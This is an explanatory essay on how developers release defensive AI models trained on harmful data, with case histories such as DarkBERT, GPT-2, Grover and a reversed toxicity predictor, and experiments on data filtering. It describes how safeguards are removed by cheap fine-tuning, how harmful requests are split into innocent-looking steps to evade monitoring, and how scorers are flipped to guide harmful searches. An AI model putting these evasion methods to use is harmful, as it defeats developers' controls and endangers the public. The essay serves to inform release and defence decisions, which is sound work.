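# How to release defensive AI models trained on harmful material

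## What these models are and how they can be released

Defensive AI models are built to detect, study or repair harm. Some flag malware or abusive text, some predict whether a candidate drug would be poisonous, and some find flaws in software so that its makers can fix them. Many learn from a harmful corpus, meaning training data that is itself dangerous, illegal or abusive, such as malware, exploit code (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), dark-web pages or hate speech. A model that has learned what attacks look like may also help people make them, so its developer has to decide who gets it, in what form and when.

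### The main families

Text classifiers sort passages into categories. *DarkBERT* (Jin, Jang and colleagues, 2023) trained one on dark-web pages to pick out threats such as the sites where ransomware gangs post stolen data. Malware detectors sort program files in much the same way. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 3.2 million files, about half of them malicious, for training and testing these detectors. It includes 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product caught at first. An attacker can misuse a detector by running draft malware past it until a version goes undetected.

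Developers build attack generators to give defenders examples to practise on. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, discuss Grover, a University of Washington model that writes fake news and can also help detect it. When Grover's developers used the detector to filter out the articles it could catch, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many such articles.

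Toxicity predictors estimate how poisonous a molecule is, so that chemists can avoid it. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins describes a program at his company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, that proposed new molecules and penalised predicted toxicity. While preparing a talk on misuse, the team reversed the scoring to reward toxicity. In under six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules above the chosen threshold, including the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons. The toxicity figures are predictions, but it took very little change to turn a defensive tool into an offensive one.

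Models that find software flaws are mostly general-purpose language models, so a harmful corpus may account for only part of their skill. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in targets where it once found a few a year. These models find the same flaws whether the user means to patch them or exploit them.

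The families differ, then, in offensive value, meaning the help a model gives an attacker beyond what the attacker already has.

### What a developer can release, and what it can take back

A developer can separately release the paper that explains the method, the training data, and the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The developer may also offer a hosted service, where the model runs on the developer's own machines and users can only send it queries. Some projects also have a component built only to produce attacks, which can be released separately too.

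Shevlane and Dafoe point out that papers, code and weights help different people. Each is most useful to those who can use it but could not have produced it. A new idea in a paper most helps skilled teams that could not quite have reached it alone. Code matters more to less skilled people, because a skilled team could rewrite it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who could not afford the training run.

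Malware researchers have published trained detectors but taken more care, in different ways, with the malware they were trained on. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) released 9,919,251 real malware files alongside its trained models, after two values in each file's header were set to zero so that the file would not run. This presumably does more to prevent accidents than to stop a determined person. Joyce and colleagues released trained classifiers, labels and numerical descriptions of the files, but not the files themselves. Users with a key to the scanning service VirusTotal can download the originals using the team's code, so VirusTotal decides who gets access.

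A developer can restrict or withdraw access after release only if it offers the model as a hosted service, because papers, data and weights stay wherever people have copied them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall weights, and that anyone who holds them can cheaply remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. On a hosted service, the developer also sees the queries. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide from the AI security company Irregular, lists the possible responses: allow, allow and monitor, allow after an identity check, refuse and monitor, or refuse. None of these fully prevents misuse, because an attacker can split a harmful request into steps that look innocent, and closing an account doesn't remove answers its owner has already saved.

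Likewise, a developer can switch off an attack-generating component that runs on its server but can't recall one published as code. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals withheld the details of its reversed scoring, but this probably gave little protection because, by Ekins's account, the generator resembled open-source software that anyone could get.

From these parts a developer can put together four broad policies.

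Full openness means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) counts a system as fully open only if its training data and every other component are also public. But the weights are what an attacker needs to run or retrain the model.

Staged access means giving the model to chosen defenders first and widening the group later, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms early access. Writers on AI often use the similar phrase "staged release" for plans that control what is released when, rather than who gets it. Examples include releasing small versions before large ones, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and publishing the paper first, then a hosted service, then the weights, as an interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed.

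Delayed release means no one outside the developer gets the model until a set date or until a condition is met. Access on request means the developer approves applicants one by one and sends them the weights or data. Grover's developers handled requests by email at first, then published the larger-model weights some months later.

A developer who hands out model files has to trust the people who receive them. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable systems because an approved user can pass the files on, but she still considers it a useful barrier. Weights can also leak before their planned release. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

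All four policies leave release decisions to developers, and developers disagree. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the tiers instead.

### The life of a software flaw

Most of the numbers relevant to these choices come from software security, where people have argued for decades about whom to tell about a flaw, and when. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between the people who find flaws and the vendors who can fix them, describes the usual process in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Someone discovers a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary. The vendor checks the report, prioritises it against other reports, and then writes and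 tests a fix, usually a patch to the code. The flaw and the fix then become public, normally under a CVE, an identifier for a recorded vulnerability, and users install the fix. This process is called coordinated disclosure, and the time a vendor gets before publication is called the disclosure window.

A patch protects users only once it is installed. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, made this point about chips and their drivers, where a patch that one vendor passes to another fixes nothing until the device's owner installs it. Silvanovich calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap". This gap is dangerous because attackers can study the patch to work out what it repairs. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before it is publicly known or before a fix exists. The broader category of known exploited vulnerabilities includes any recorded flaw for which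 there is evidence of real attacks.

Two disclosure windows have been standard, 45 days and 90 days. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish every reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends the figure as a compromise. Large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, but without a deadline, the people who find flaws often publish them anyway to pressure the vendor to act. Project Zero allowed 90 days, and from 2021 an extra 30 for the patch to reach users. Most such policies shorten the window for flaws under active attack and lengthen it for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

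The 90-day window is now shrinking. In November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days, and its flat 90-day window will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich's reason is that language models let attackers derive an exploit from a patch almost at once, so withholding the details after the patch protects nobody. The cut is gradual because vendors warned that a sudden one would expose users to flaws still awaiting a fix. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) moves faster, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. Anthropic says the old norms assumed that two people would seldom find the same bug independently, and it now sees that happen more often. Measurements from before about 2025 therefore describe a slower contest and may overstate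 the head start available today.

The public vulnerability database sometimes lists a flaw before a fixed version is available. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers flaws in the Java package collection Maven, found that in about 12% of cases the listing came after the fix was in the code but before any fixed version was out. In another 6%, the listing came before the fix was even in the code. Projects that relied on the faulty package then waited weeks to months for a version they could install.

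Open records of exploited flaws also lack key dates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They found a public disclosure date for 98%, but a fix date for only 15.7% and the date the flaw was reported to the vendor for none. So nobody can work out from these records how long vendors took to fix exploited flaws after learning of them. The exploitation dates are also unreliable, because nearly two thirds are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be years after the first attack.

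### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

AI developers took much of their language for release decisions from computer security. OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The comparison makes some sense because flaw reports and defensive models can both help attackers as well as defenders, and keeping either secret is useful only while attackers lack the same knowledge. The practice of telling some people first also applies to models. Before publishing a flaw report, CERT/CC shares it with vendors, trusted experts and, where it thinks they are at risk, operators of critical infrastructure, which is effectively staged access.

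The analogy fails when it comes to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing a software flaw so often favours the defender. Attackers had a fair chance of finding the flaw anyway, and the vendor can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Once everyone has installed it, knowing about the flaw is almost useless.

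No vendor can issue a patch that ends the misuse of a released model. Attackers can use it against many targets, and when one improves its defences, they can still use it against the others. Often the weakness they exploit isn't in software. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, relying on people's trust in a familiar voice. Nobody can patch that trust, or would much want to remove it. No update can protect people against a new nerve agent either. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse will, on balance, damage security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

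They were writing in 2020, mainly with text generators in mind, and their conclusion fits some kinds of model better than others. It seems strongest for toxicity predictors. Detectors fall in between, since a developer can retrain one on the attacks it missed, as with Grover, although attackers can then start again. The analogy is much closer for models that find software flaws, because someone can fix each flaw they find. Even so, such a model is more like a supply of flaws than a single flaw, so patching everything it finds today makes it less useful for attacking today's software but does little to protect the code that people write next year.

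A disclosure window also pressures a particular vendor to finish a particular job. Holding back a model for 90 days puts no one under that pressure, so the delay helps only if defenders use the time.

### Three quantities

Whether to withhold a model, and for how long, therefore turns on three quantities that evidence has to supply.

One is offensive value, which a researcher has to measure by comparing attackers who have the model with the same attackers using whatever else they can get. The comparison has to include less capable attackers, because a state agency may gain nothing from a model that would greatly help a small criminal group.

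Another is the length of the head start, the time during which defenders have a capability that attackers lack. It ends when attackers build the capability themselves, steal it, or download an equivalent that someone else has published. An estimate of how long withholding will work has to account for publication by others, even if developers should ignore it when deciding whether to release a model, as Shevlane and Dafoe reasonably argue. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

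The last is repair capacity, the rate at which people can check reported flaws, fix them and install the fixes. Suppose a model exposes 1,000 flaws and defenders can repair 100 a month. With a three-month head start, they repair 300 and leave 700 open to whoever gets the model next. Doubling either the repair rate or the head start would raise the number repaired to 600. In practice, repair capacity may well be the tighter limit. Anthropic, for example, agrees on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large batch of findings. Some harms can't be repaired, including most of what a reversed toxicity predictor could produce, and withholding the model for three months only delays them by three months.

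## Case histories of release decisions

Few developers have measured offensive value, head start or repair capacity before deciding what to release, and most have relied on judgement instead. A few of these decisions are documented well enough to trace from the training data to what happened after release.

### DarkBERT

Jin and colleagues built DarkBERT for analysts who monitor criminal sites, where people use slang and formats that seldom appear in training data from the ordinary web. S2W, a South Korean data-intelligence company, and the university KAIST ran the project jointly. Their crawler started from public lists of dark-web addresses, followed the links it found, and saved the text of about 6.1 million English pages. It discarded images and other media because some would have been illegal to hold.

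The DarkBERT team left most of this text out of the training data. They threw out very short pages, which were mainly error messages and login screens, and very long ones, which were mainly lists of keywords. They then used a classifier to sort the remaining 5.4 million pages into nine topics. Pornography made up 41.7% of these pages, so the team deleted pages at random from the largest topics. They also removed duplicates from every topic. This left 1.7 million pages, or 5.83 gigabytes of text. Hacking pages fell from about 801,000 to 57,000, largely because three quarters of that material was duplicated, and made up only about 4% of the final text.

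The team also made a masked copy of the corpus, replacing email, web, IP and cryptocurrency addresses with placeholders. They also replaced any unbroken string of 38 or more characters, which caught file fingerprints and stray pieces of program code. They trained one model on the raw text and another on the masked text, for about 15 days each. Both started from RoBERTa, an improved version of Google's text model BERT. Models of this family learn by guessing hidden words, and people use them mainly to classify text. They aren't built to hold a conversation or write long passages.

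The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of targets it finds. A perfect score is 100. The DarkBERT column shows the masked version, and the BERT column shows the better of two variants.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | DarkBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pages by topic, CoDA dataset | 92.8 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| Sorting pages by topic, DUTA dataset | 78.2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
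| Spotting ransomware gangs' leak sites | 70.8 | 44.3 | 84.1 |
| Spotting forum threads that deserve an analyst's attention | 28.8 | 18.7 | 54.2 |

Training on the harmful corpus improved page sorting by about one point over RoBERTa. The gain was far larger on the two specialised tasks, but those tests were small, with 105 pages from leak sites and 249 noteworthy threads. RoBERTa also did much worse than BERT on both, which is odd given that DarkBERT is RoBERTa with extra training. Some of the gap may come from unstable training on few examples. DarkBERT still missed more than half of the noteworthy threads.

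Jin and colleagues planned to release only the masked model and kept the raw model and training corpus within the project. Defenders seem to have lost almost nothing as a result. The two versions scored within a tenth of a point of each other on CoDA, and the masked one did better on leak sites. The team also tried to extract sensitive details from the masked model by having it fill in blanks, and concluded that this was infeasible. More determined attacks might get further.

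The masked model was available on request. In comments on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, a DarkBERT author wrote that the team was preparing a consent form that would allow academic research only. The same author later posted a link for requests and told an applicant who had used the wrong email address that they could reapply from their institutional one. S2W's *AI Language Model Specialized in Darkweb (DarkBERT)* (2023) also described the model as available on request.

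Limiting access to academics can exclude the people a defensive model is meant for. In *DarkBERT is trained with data from the Dark Web*, the journalist Hahn took the intended users to be law enforcement agencies but could not establish whether they would get access. Hahn also thought a leak was conceivable, because Meta had recently shared its LLaMA model with researchers on similar terms and it had soon leaked.

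### Did criminals get hold of it?

By August 2023, a seller using the name CanadianKingpin12 claimed to have access to S2W's model, according to Dark Reading. The seller, who was already advertising the criminal chatbot FraudGPT, told Daniel Kelley, a researcher at the security firm SlashNext, about two new products named DarkBART and DarkBERT. The seller also sent Kelley a video as proof of access. eSecurity Planet reported Kelley's speculation that the seller might have obtained the model by posing as a researcher, which is a predictable way for access on request to fail.

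The claim is weak. Security Boulevard's *After WormGPT and FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBART are on the Horizon* (2023) reports that the seller first spoke of developing a bot named DarkBERT, then later of already having access to it. The seller also promised chatbots that could use Google Lens to send images along with text. S2W's model can neither chat nor send images, so the seller would have needed at least one other, quite different model to generate the replies. A video from the seller is weak evidence, since anyone can rename a chatbot.

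*Surging Hype*, by the security company Trend Micro, reported that the advert offered four very similar criminal models in a single post, that the post disappeared after a week, and that several signs pointed to a scam. According to SecurityWeek's summary of Trend Micro's earlier findings, its researchers had identified only one real criminal language model, WormGPT, and grouped DarkBERT with the offerings that made big claims without a demonstration. Nobody appears to have produced files or outputs that tie the criminal product to S2W's weights.

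The claim remains unsubstantiated and was probably false, which is some evidence that the access restrictions worked during their first months. It doesn't show whether any approved users quietly passed the model on, since they would have had no reason to publicize it.

### GPT-2 and release in steps

Developers of defensive models took much of their thinking about release from GPT-2, which was not itself a defensive model. OpenAI trained it to continue text, using about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper and the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code from the public, citing the risk of mass-produced fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the version with 355 million parameters in May,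 the one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

While releasing GPT-2 in stages, OpenAI gave outside research groups early access. One group, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of news text from each size of model. The largest scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI cited the small gain between the top two sizes as a reason to release the largest. That gain is a rough measure of how much the release would help attackers, since they could already download the smaller versions. Another group, at the Middlebury Institute, found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for their ideologies. OpenAI released the full version anyway, and said that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

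In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had worked from the published paper, rebuilt the withheld dataset themselves, and trained the model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own version some ten weeks later, and withholding it for those ten weeks can't have protected anyone much.

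The staged release of GPT-2 suited a model that came in several sizes, each a modest step up from the last. A developer with a single model has no smaller version to release first. The developer can still widen access group by group, but will then learn only how the chosen users behave, and they are presumably the least likely to misuse the model.

### GPT-4chan and HateBERT

Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, released GPT-4chan in June 2022 without staging the release. He had fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J, on more than 100 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist and violent abuse. Academics had already published the posts as a dataset for studying online hate. Kilcher's purpose was closer to a prank than to defence, although he reported that the model scored higher than GPT-J on a test of truthfulness. He ran bots that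 used the model to post tens of thousands of messages on the board, and many users took the bots for people. He also put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

Hugging Face limited access to the model and then disabled downloads, all within days. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies kept circulating elsewhere. Several hundred researchers signed a letter condemning Kilcher's deployment of the bots. The restriction signalled disapproval and made the model harder for newcomers to find, but it did not affect the existing copies or the base model and harmful corpus used to make it, which were both public.

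HateBERT's weights and training corpus were both made public, and the release attracted hardly any attention. In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) gave BERT further training on about 1.5 million messages from Reddit communities banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content, so that it could better detect abuse. The model beat ordinary BERT by between one and four points on three standard test sets. Other researchers have since used it widely as a starting point for abuse detectors, and nobody seems to have documented serious misuse.

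The release decisions for HateBERT and DarkBERT seem inconsistent. Both models belong to the same family, are of similar size, and classify text, but HateBERT's team published everything, while DarkBERT's team checked applicants' institutions. Privacy justifies some of the difference, because dark-web pages contain stolen personal details and links to illegal material, and a team can't be sure that its masks caught all of them. But this concern applies far more strongly to the corpus than to the masked model. On offensive value alone, it's hard to see why the masked DarkBERT needed more protection than HateBERT. The outcomes for HateBERT and GPT-4chan differed mostly because GPT-4chan writes abuse fluently and at length, while HateBERT can recognise it.

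### Malware files and illegal images

The risk in releasing SOREL-20M lay in the training data, a malware collection that Harang and Rudd released in 2020 with the files disabled. The security company Sophos, which published it with the threat-intelligence firm ReversingLabs, wanted to give academics a dataset as large as those security companies use. Researchers outside those companies had mostly had to work with small private collections, so they could not compare their detectors. Sophos released the malware files but withheld the harmless ones, publishing only numerical descriptions of them, presumably because commercial software is copyrighted.

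Sophos conceded that a skilled person could make the malware run again, but argued that the samples would be of little use to attackers. They had been circulating for some time, most antivirus products already recognised them, and an attacker could get working malware more easily elsewhere. This seems right for any individual file, but less obviously so for ten million labelled files in one place, which an attacker could use to train a stand-in for a commercial detector and then test new malware against it. Nobody seems to have traced an attack to the collection, although it is hard to imagine how anyone would. The later EMBER2024 team chose to leave its files with VirusTotal rather than release them, so the field has not settled on one approach.

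The law largely determines how detectors of child abuse images can be released. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, with narrow exceptions, so an ordinary researcher can't lawfully assemble or share a training set. Platforms mostly match uploads against digital fingerprints of known images, which bodies such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children compile. Recognising a new image takes a trained classifier, and its developer has to work with one of the few organisations that are legally allowed to hold the data. Companies tend to offer these classifiers as a service to approved partners, as Google does with its Content Safety API.

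This arrangement keeps the harmful corpus about as closed as it can be, but it also prevents independent researchers from rerunning the training or measuring how often the classifier wrongly flags a family photograph. The platforms that depend on the classifier largely have to trust the developer's figures.

### Release terms in 2026

Researchers now often set different release terms for different parts of a project. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained two language models against each other, one to write disguised harmful requests and the other to refuse them. They release the defending model's weights, training code and evaluation tools, but withhold the attacking model's weights. They also release an archive of the attacks with the operational details removed. Anyone who wants the unedited archive has to sign an agreement not to misuse it.

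Splitting the release this way is sensible, because most defenders only need the defending model. How much protection it gives depends on how hard it is to rebuild what was withheld. The paper describes the training method in full, so a capable team could probably make its own attacking model. Withholding the weights therefore mainly stops people who lack the skill or computing power to do this, which fits Shevlane and Dafoe's account of who benefits most from access to weights.

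*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) sets out the most detailed release terms. The collection holds 1,554 requests for malicious code, for testing whether a model refuses. The code and labels are to be open to everyone. The requests go only to "bona fide researchers" who apply, and the terms forbid using them to train a model to produce more malicious code. Before opening any access, Young and Moody give the maintainers of the four source collections 14 days to review the release. If an original author asks them to remove material, they promise to acknowledge the request within five business days and remove the text within 30.

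These deadlines resemble those in coordinated disclosure, except that the maintainers of a prompt collection have nothing to patch. The notice lets them object, and the takedown promise mainly addresses copyright, since two of the four collections had no explicit licence. The gate can't do much for security either, because all the requests come from collections that were already public. It may still discourage casual misuse, and lets the authors find out who is using the data.

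Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) set the strictest terms. Their paper, *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, studies the altered spellings and code words that people use to get past content moderation. The researchers withhold the full dataset, prompts and code from the public. To get access, applicants must be validated researchers with a documented safety, governance or harm-reduction agenda, and must make commitments about handling the data. The paper still compares how well the evasion strategies work, so readers learn the results but would have to write their own examples.

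In all three projects, the people who made the material also decide who may have it. Apart from these conditions, they publish no standard for judging applications and no way to appeal. Young and Moody set deadlines for answering people whose data they used, but not for answering access requests.

### How often applicants get access

If applicants rarely get an answer, offering access on request effectively delays release indefinitely. The success rate of requests therefore matters, but nobody seems to have published one for gated AI models or harmful datasets.

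There is little evidence about who has been given access to DarkBERT. On the page where Jin and colleagues host the model, one user reported having access and another reported trying without success. S2W AI's listing, which dates the model's last update to July 2024, shows 578 downloads, but one person can download it many times. The listing does not give the number of applications or refusals.

*Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) measured how often medical researchers keep a similar promise. It covered 1,792 biomedical articles whose authors had stated in print that they were willing to share their data. When contacted, only 254 replied, and 122, or 6.8%, sent the data. The rate for gated models is probably higher, because the files are already on a server and approving someone may take a single click, while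 a medical researcher has to find old records and perhaps remove patients' details. But in both cases, answering requests is unpaid work that continues for years after publication, and the person who promised to do it may have changed jobs.

The opposite error, approving someone who lied, is just as poorly measured. An institutional email address shows that an applicant belongs to a university, but not much about their intentions. A developer could fairly easily publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals, the median wait, and any approvals it later revoked. Without such figures, it is impossible to tell whether a gate mostly stops attackers or defenders.

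### The release that did not happen

DarkBERT, GPT-2, HateBERT and SOREL-20M were all released to outsiders, and none led to publicly documented serious misuse. Four cases are too few to offer much reassurance. Even if half of all such releases led to serious misuse, and every instance became public, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in four releases.

Most misuse of released models probably wouldn't become public. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer leaves no record with the developer, and a victim of fraud or malware can rarely tell which model helped the attacker. The public learned about GPT-4chan's bots because Kilcher made a video about them. Public reports therefore overrepresent misuse by people who want attention.

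The harder problem is that each developer made only one choice, so we can't see how the alternative would have turned out. The lack of reported misuse of DarkBERT might mean that the gate kept criminals out, that the model would have been useless to them anyway, or that somebody misused it unnoticed. HateBERT, a similar model released to everyone, has no reported misuse either, which makes it somewhat more likely that there was little misuse for DarkBERT's gate to prevent. But the two models were trained on different material, and criminals may want different things from them.

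GPT-2 offers the best comparison, because outsiders published an equivalent model while OpenAI was still withholding the full version. But nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019. Models that developers decided not to release at all are even harder to study, because many of those decisions were presumably never described in a paper, and the defenders who would have used the models don't know what they missed.

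These cases are also a poor guide to the models that developers have to decide about now. DarkBERT and HateBERT only classify text, and GPT-2 was weak even by the standards of 2022. None of them could find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it. The lack of visible harm from classifiers is a fair reason to worry less about releasing another one, but it says almost nothing about the risk of releasing a model that can do an attacker's work.

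## Experiments on what harmful training data adds

Unlike release histories, experiments can show how much of a model's offensive value came from its harmful corpus. They compare the model with a similar one trained without that material. Restricting a model is worth the burden on defenders only if the model gives attackers help they couldn't already get.

Training a model to recognise harm can help attackers in three ways. They can use a model that scores harm to guide a search for harmful things. A generator built to train a detector can also be used on its own. Training in a field can make a model better at both attack and defence.

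Much depends on what the model produces. An encoder such as DarkBERT only helps label text, while a generative model writes text or code that an attacker can use directly.

### Using a scorer to steer a search

An encoder can still help an attacker who pairs it with a generator. The generator produces candidates, the encoder ranks them by harm score, and the generator uses the ranking to produce new ones. Whoever runs this loop can set it to favour high harm scores instead of penalising them.

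The best-known demonstration is the reversed toxicity predictor, which Ekins and his colleagues Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi described in 2022. They reversed only the toxicity part of the scoring, so the program still rewarded predicted biological activity. The known chemical weapons it proposed were not in the training data, so it hadn't copied them.

The study shows less than the headlines suggested because nobody physically made any of the molecules, as King's College London (2022) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*.

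The study also had no control to test what an outsider could have done with free tools alone, so it can't show how much the company's software added. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI proposing more. That is a fair challenge to the study's offensive value, but it doesn't make the reversal any harder to carry out.

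Urbina and his co-authors recommended offering such models as a hosted service, with code and data available on request. But a user who can get a toxicity score for any molecule can still use the scores to find the most toxic ones. Returning only "safe" or "unsafe" would provide much less information for that search than a precise score. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue more generally that simpler ways of interacting with a model can limit misuse but make the model somewhat less useful to legitimate users.

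How much a scorer helps an attacker also depends on which part of the attacker's job is hard. People can already write abuse and recognize it, so they learn little from a hate-speech scorer except whether a filter will catch what they wrote. A program can easily list possible changes to a protein, but it is hard to know which ones work, so a protein encoder might be risky even though it doesn't generate proteins.

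### Using a generator without its detector

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of ordinary news to write an article from a headline, date and outlet. They then turned an earlier snapshot of the same model into a detector by adding a final layer that labels an article as human-written or machine-written. They trained the detector on 5,000 articles of each kind.

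Detection worked because the generator excluded the words to which it assigned the lowest probability. This kept its articles coherent, but human writers do sometimes use such words. A detector that assigns similar probabilities to words can detect that they are missing.

The largest detector classified 92% of articles correctly. The paper's summary compares this with 73% for the best existing detectors, but those were smaller models. The table shows accuracy against the largest generator, on a test where guessing would score 50%.

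| Detector size (parameters) | Grover | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.6% | not tested | no such version |
| About 350 million | 79.5% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| About 120 million | 71.3% | 67.7% | 67.2% |

At equal size, Grover led GPT-2 by 9.4 points for the medium models and 3.6 for the small ones. They have the same architecture, so most of that lead presumably comes from training on news instead of general web pages. Model size accounts for much of the rest of the main reported gap. Grover's detector also identified 96% of articles by the largest GPT-2, although it had trained only on Grover's output.

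To measure the threat, Grover's developers asked paid raters how trustworthy various articles seemed. Human-written propaganda scored 2.19 out of 3, and 2.42 after Grover rewrote it. The experiment didn't compare Grover with GPT-2, whose smaller versions anyone could already download, so it doesn't show how much releasing Grover added to the threat.

Zellers and colleagues argued that Grover should be released because defenders would have little recourse against generated news if every good generator stayed private. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers added that the danger was limited, because Grover's articles were easy to detect and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep them on message. The model could also be copied cheaply, since the largest version cost about $35,000 to train, and a serious attacker would probably build something bigger. The team published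 the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. Zellers complained that vetting took a lot of time and that the team had made up the rules by itself.

The argument that copying is cheap applies to defenders too. If an attacker can afford $35,000, so can a large platform, though perhaps not a university group. The better argument for release is that one public model saves many small defenders from each paying for their own.

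Another of the team's experiments shows that defenders can get much of the benefit of the strongest generator from a weaker one plus a few captured articles. With only 16 to 256 examples of the strongest generator's writing, the detector did no better than guessing. When the team added articles from the middle-sized generator to the training set, accuracy rose to about 78%. Defenders would still need the large detector, though, and someone could probably turn it back into a generator with some extra training. Hosting the detector instead of releasing its weights would avoid that, but outside researchers could no longer study how it works.

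### When training improves attack and defence together

The hardest case is a model whose knowledge is equally useful to attackers and defenders, such as one that finds software flaws. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) gives the biological example of a model that designs antibodies against influenza, which someone could misuse to improve how a virus attaches to cells. Such a model has no separate attack component that its developer could withhold.

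To measure what harmful training data adds, researchers train one model on a full dataset and a matching model on the same data with one subject removed, then compare the two. They then fine-tune the filtered model on the missing material to see how easily an attacker could restore the ability.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared language models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The stricter filter used a list of keywords to remove documents related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. The models were tested on questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are not very dangerous themselves. On the version of the test that is hardest to pass without the relevant knowledge, the filtered models scored no better than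 chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. But they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The corpus had given the unfiltered model facts that a user with a search engine can also supply. O'Brien and colleagues note that this user could also just read the passage, so the model may not be adding much.

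In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for harmful material and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold cut in computing power. Both effects were larger in larger models, which suggests that a specialised corpus adds more to a large model than to a small one.

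The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Defensive models often have to make similarly fine distinctions, such as between two families of malware, so a developer who removes the harmful corpus may also lose the defensive skill.

The effect of harmful training data also depends on what kind it is. Filtering out toxic text hasn't reliably made models harder to turn toxic, and has sometimes made them easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, training on exploits helps attackers more than training on hate speech does, because a model can be abusive without knowing any rare facts.

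### How cheaply an attacker can restore what is missing

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing. Their own experiment used protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as BERT learns from sentences. They trained models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

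Larger unfiltered models were better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. Filtered models gained only 36% as much from increased size (margin of error 13% to 60%), though they gained 99% as much on other proteins. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and the filter made almost no difference for some others. A developer who reported only the average could therefore badly misjudge the risk from a particular virus.

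Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding the data because most of it is public.

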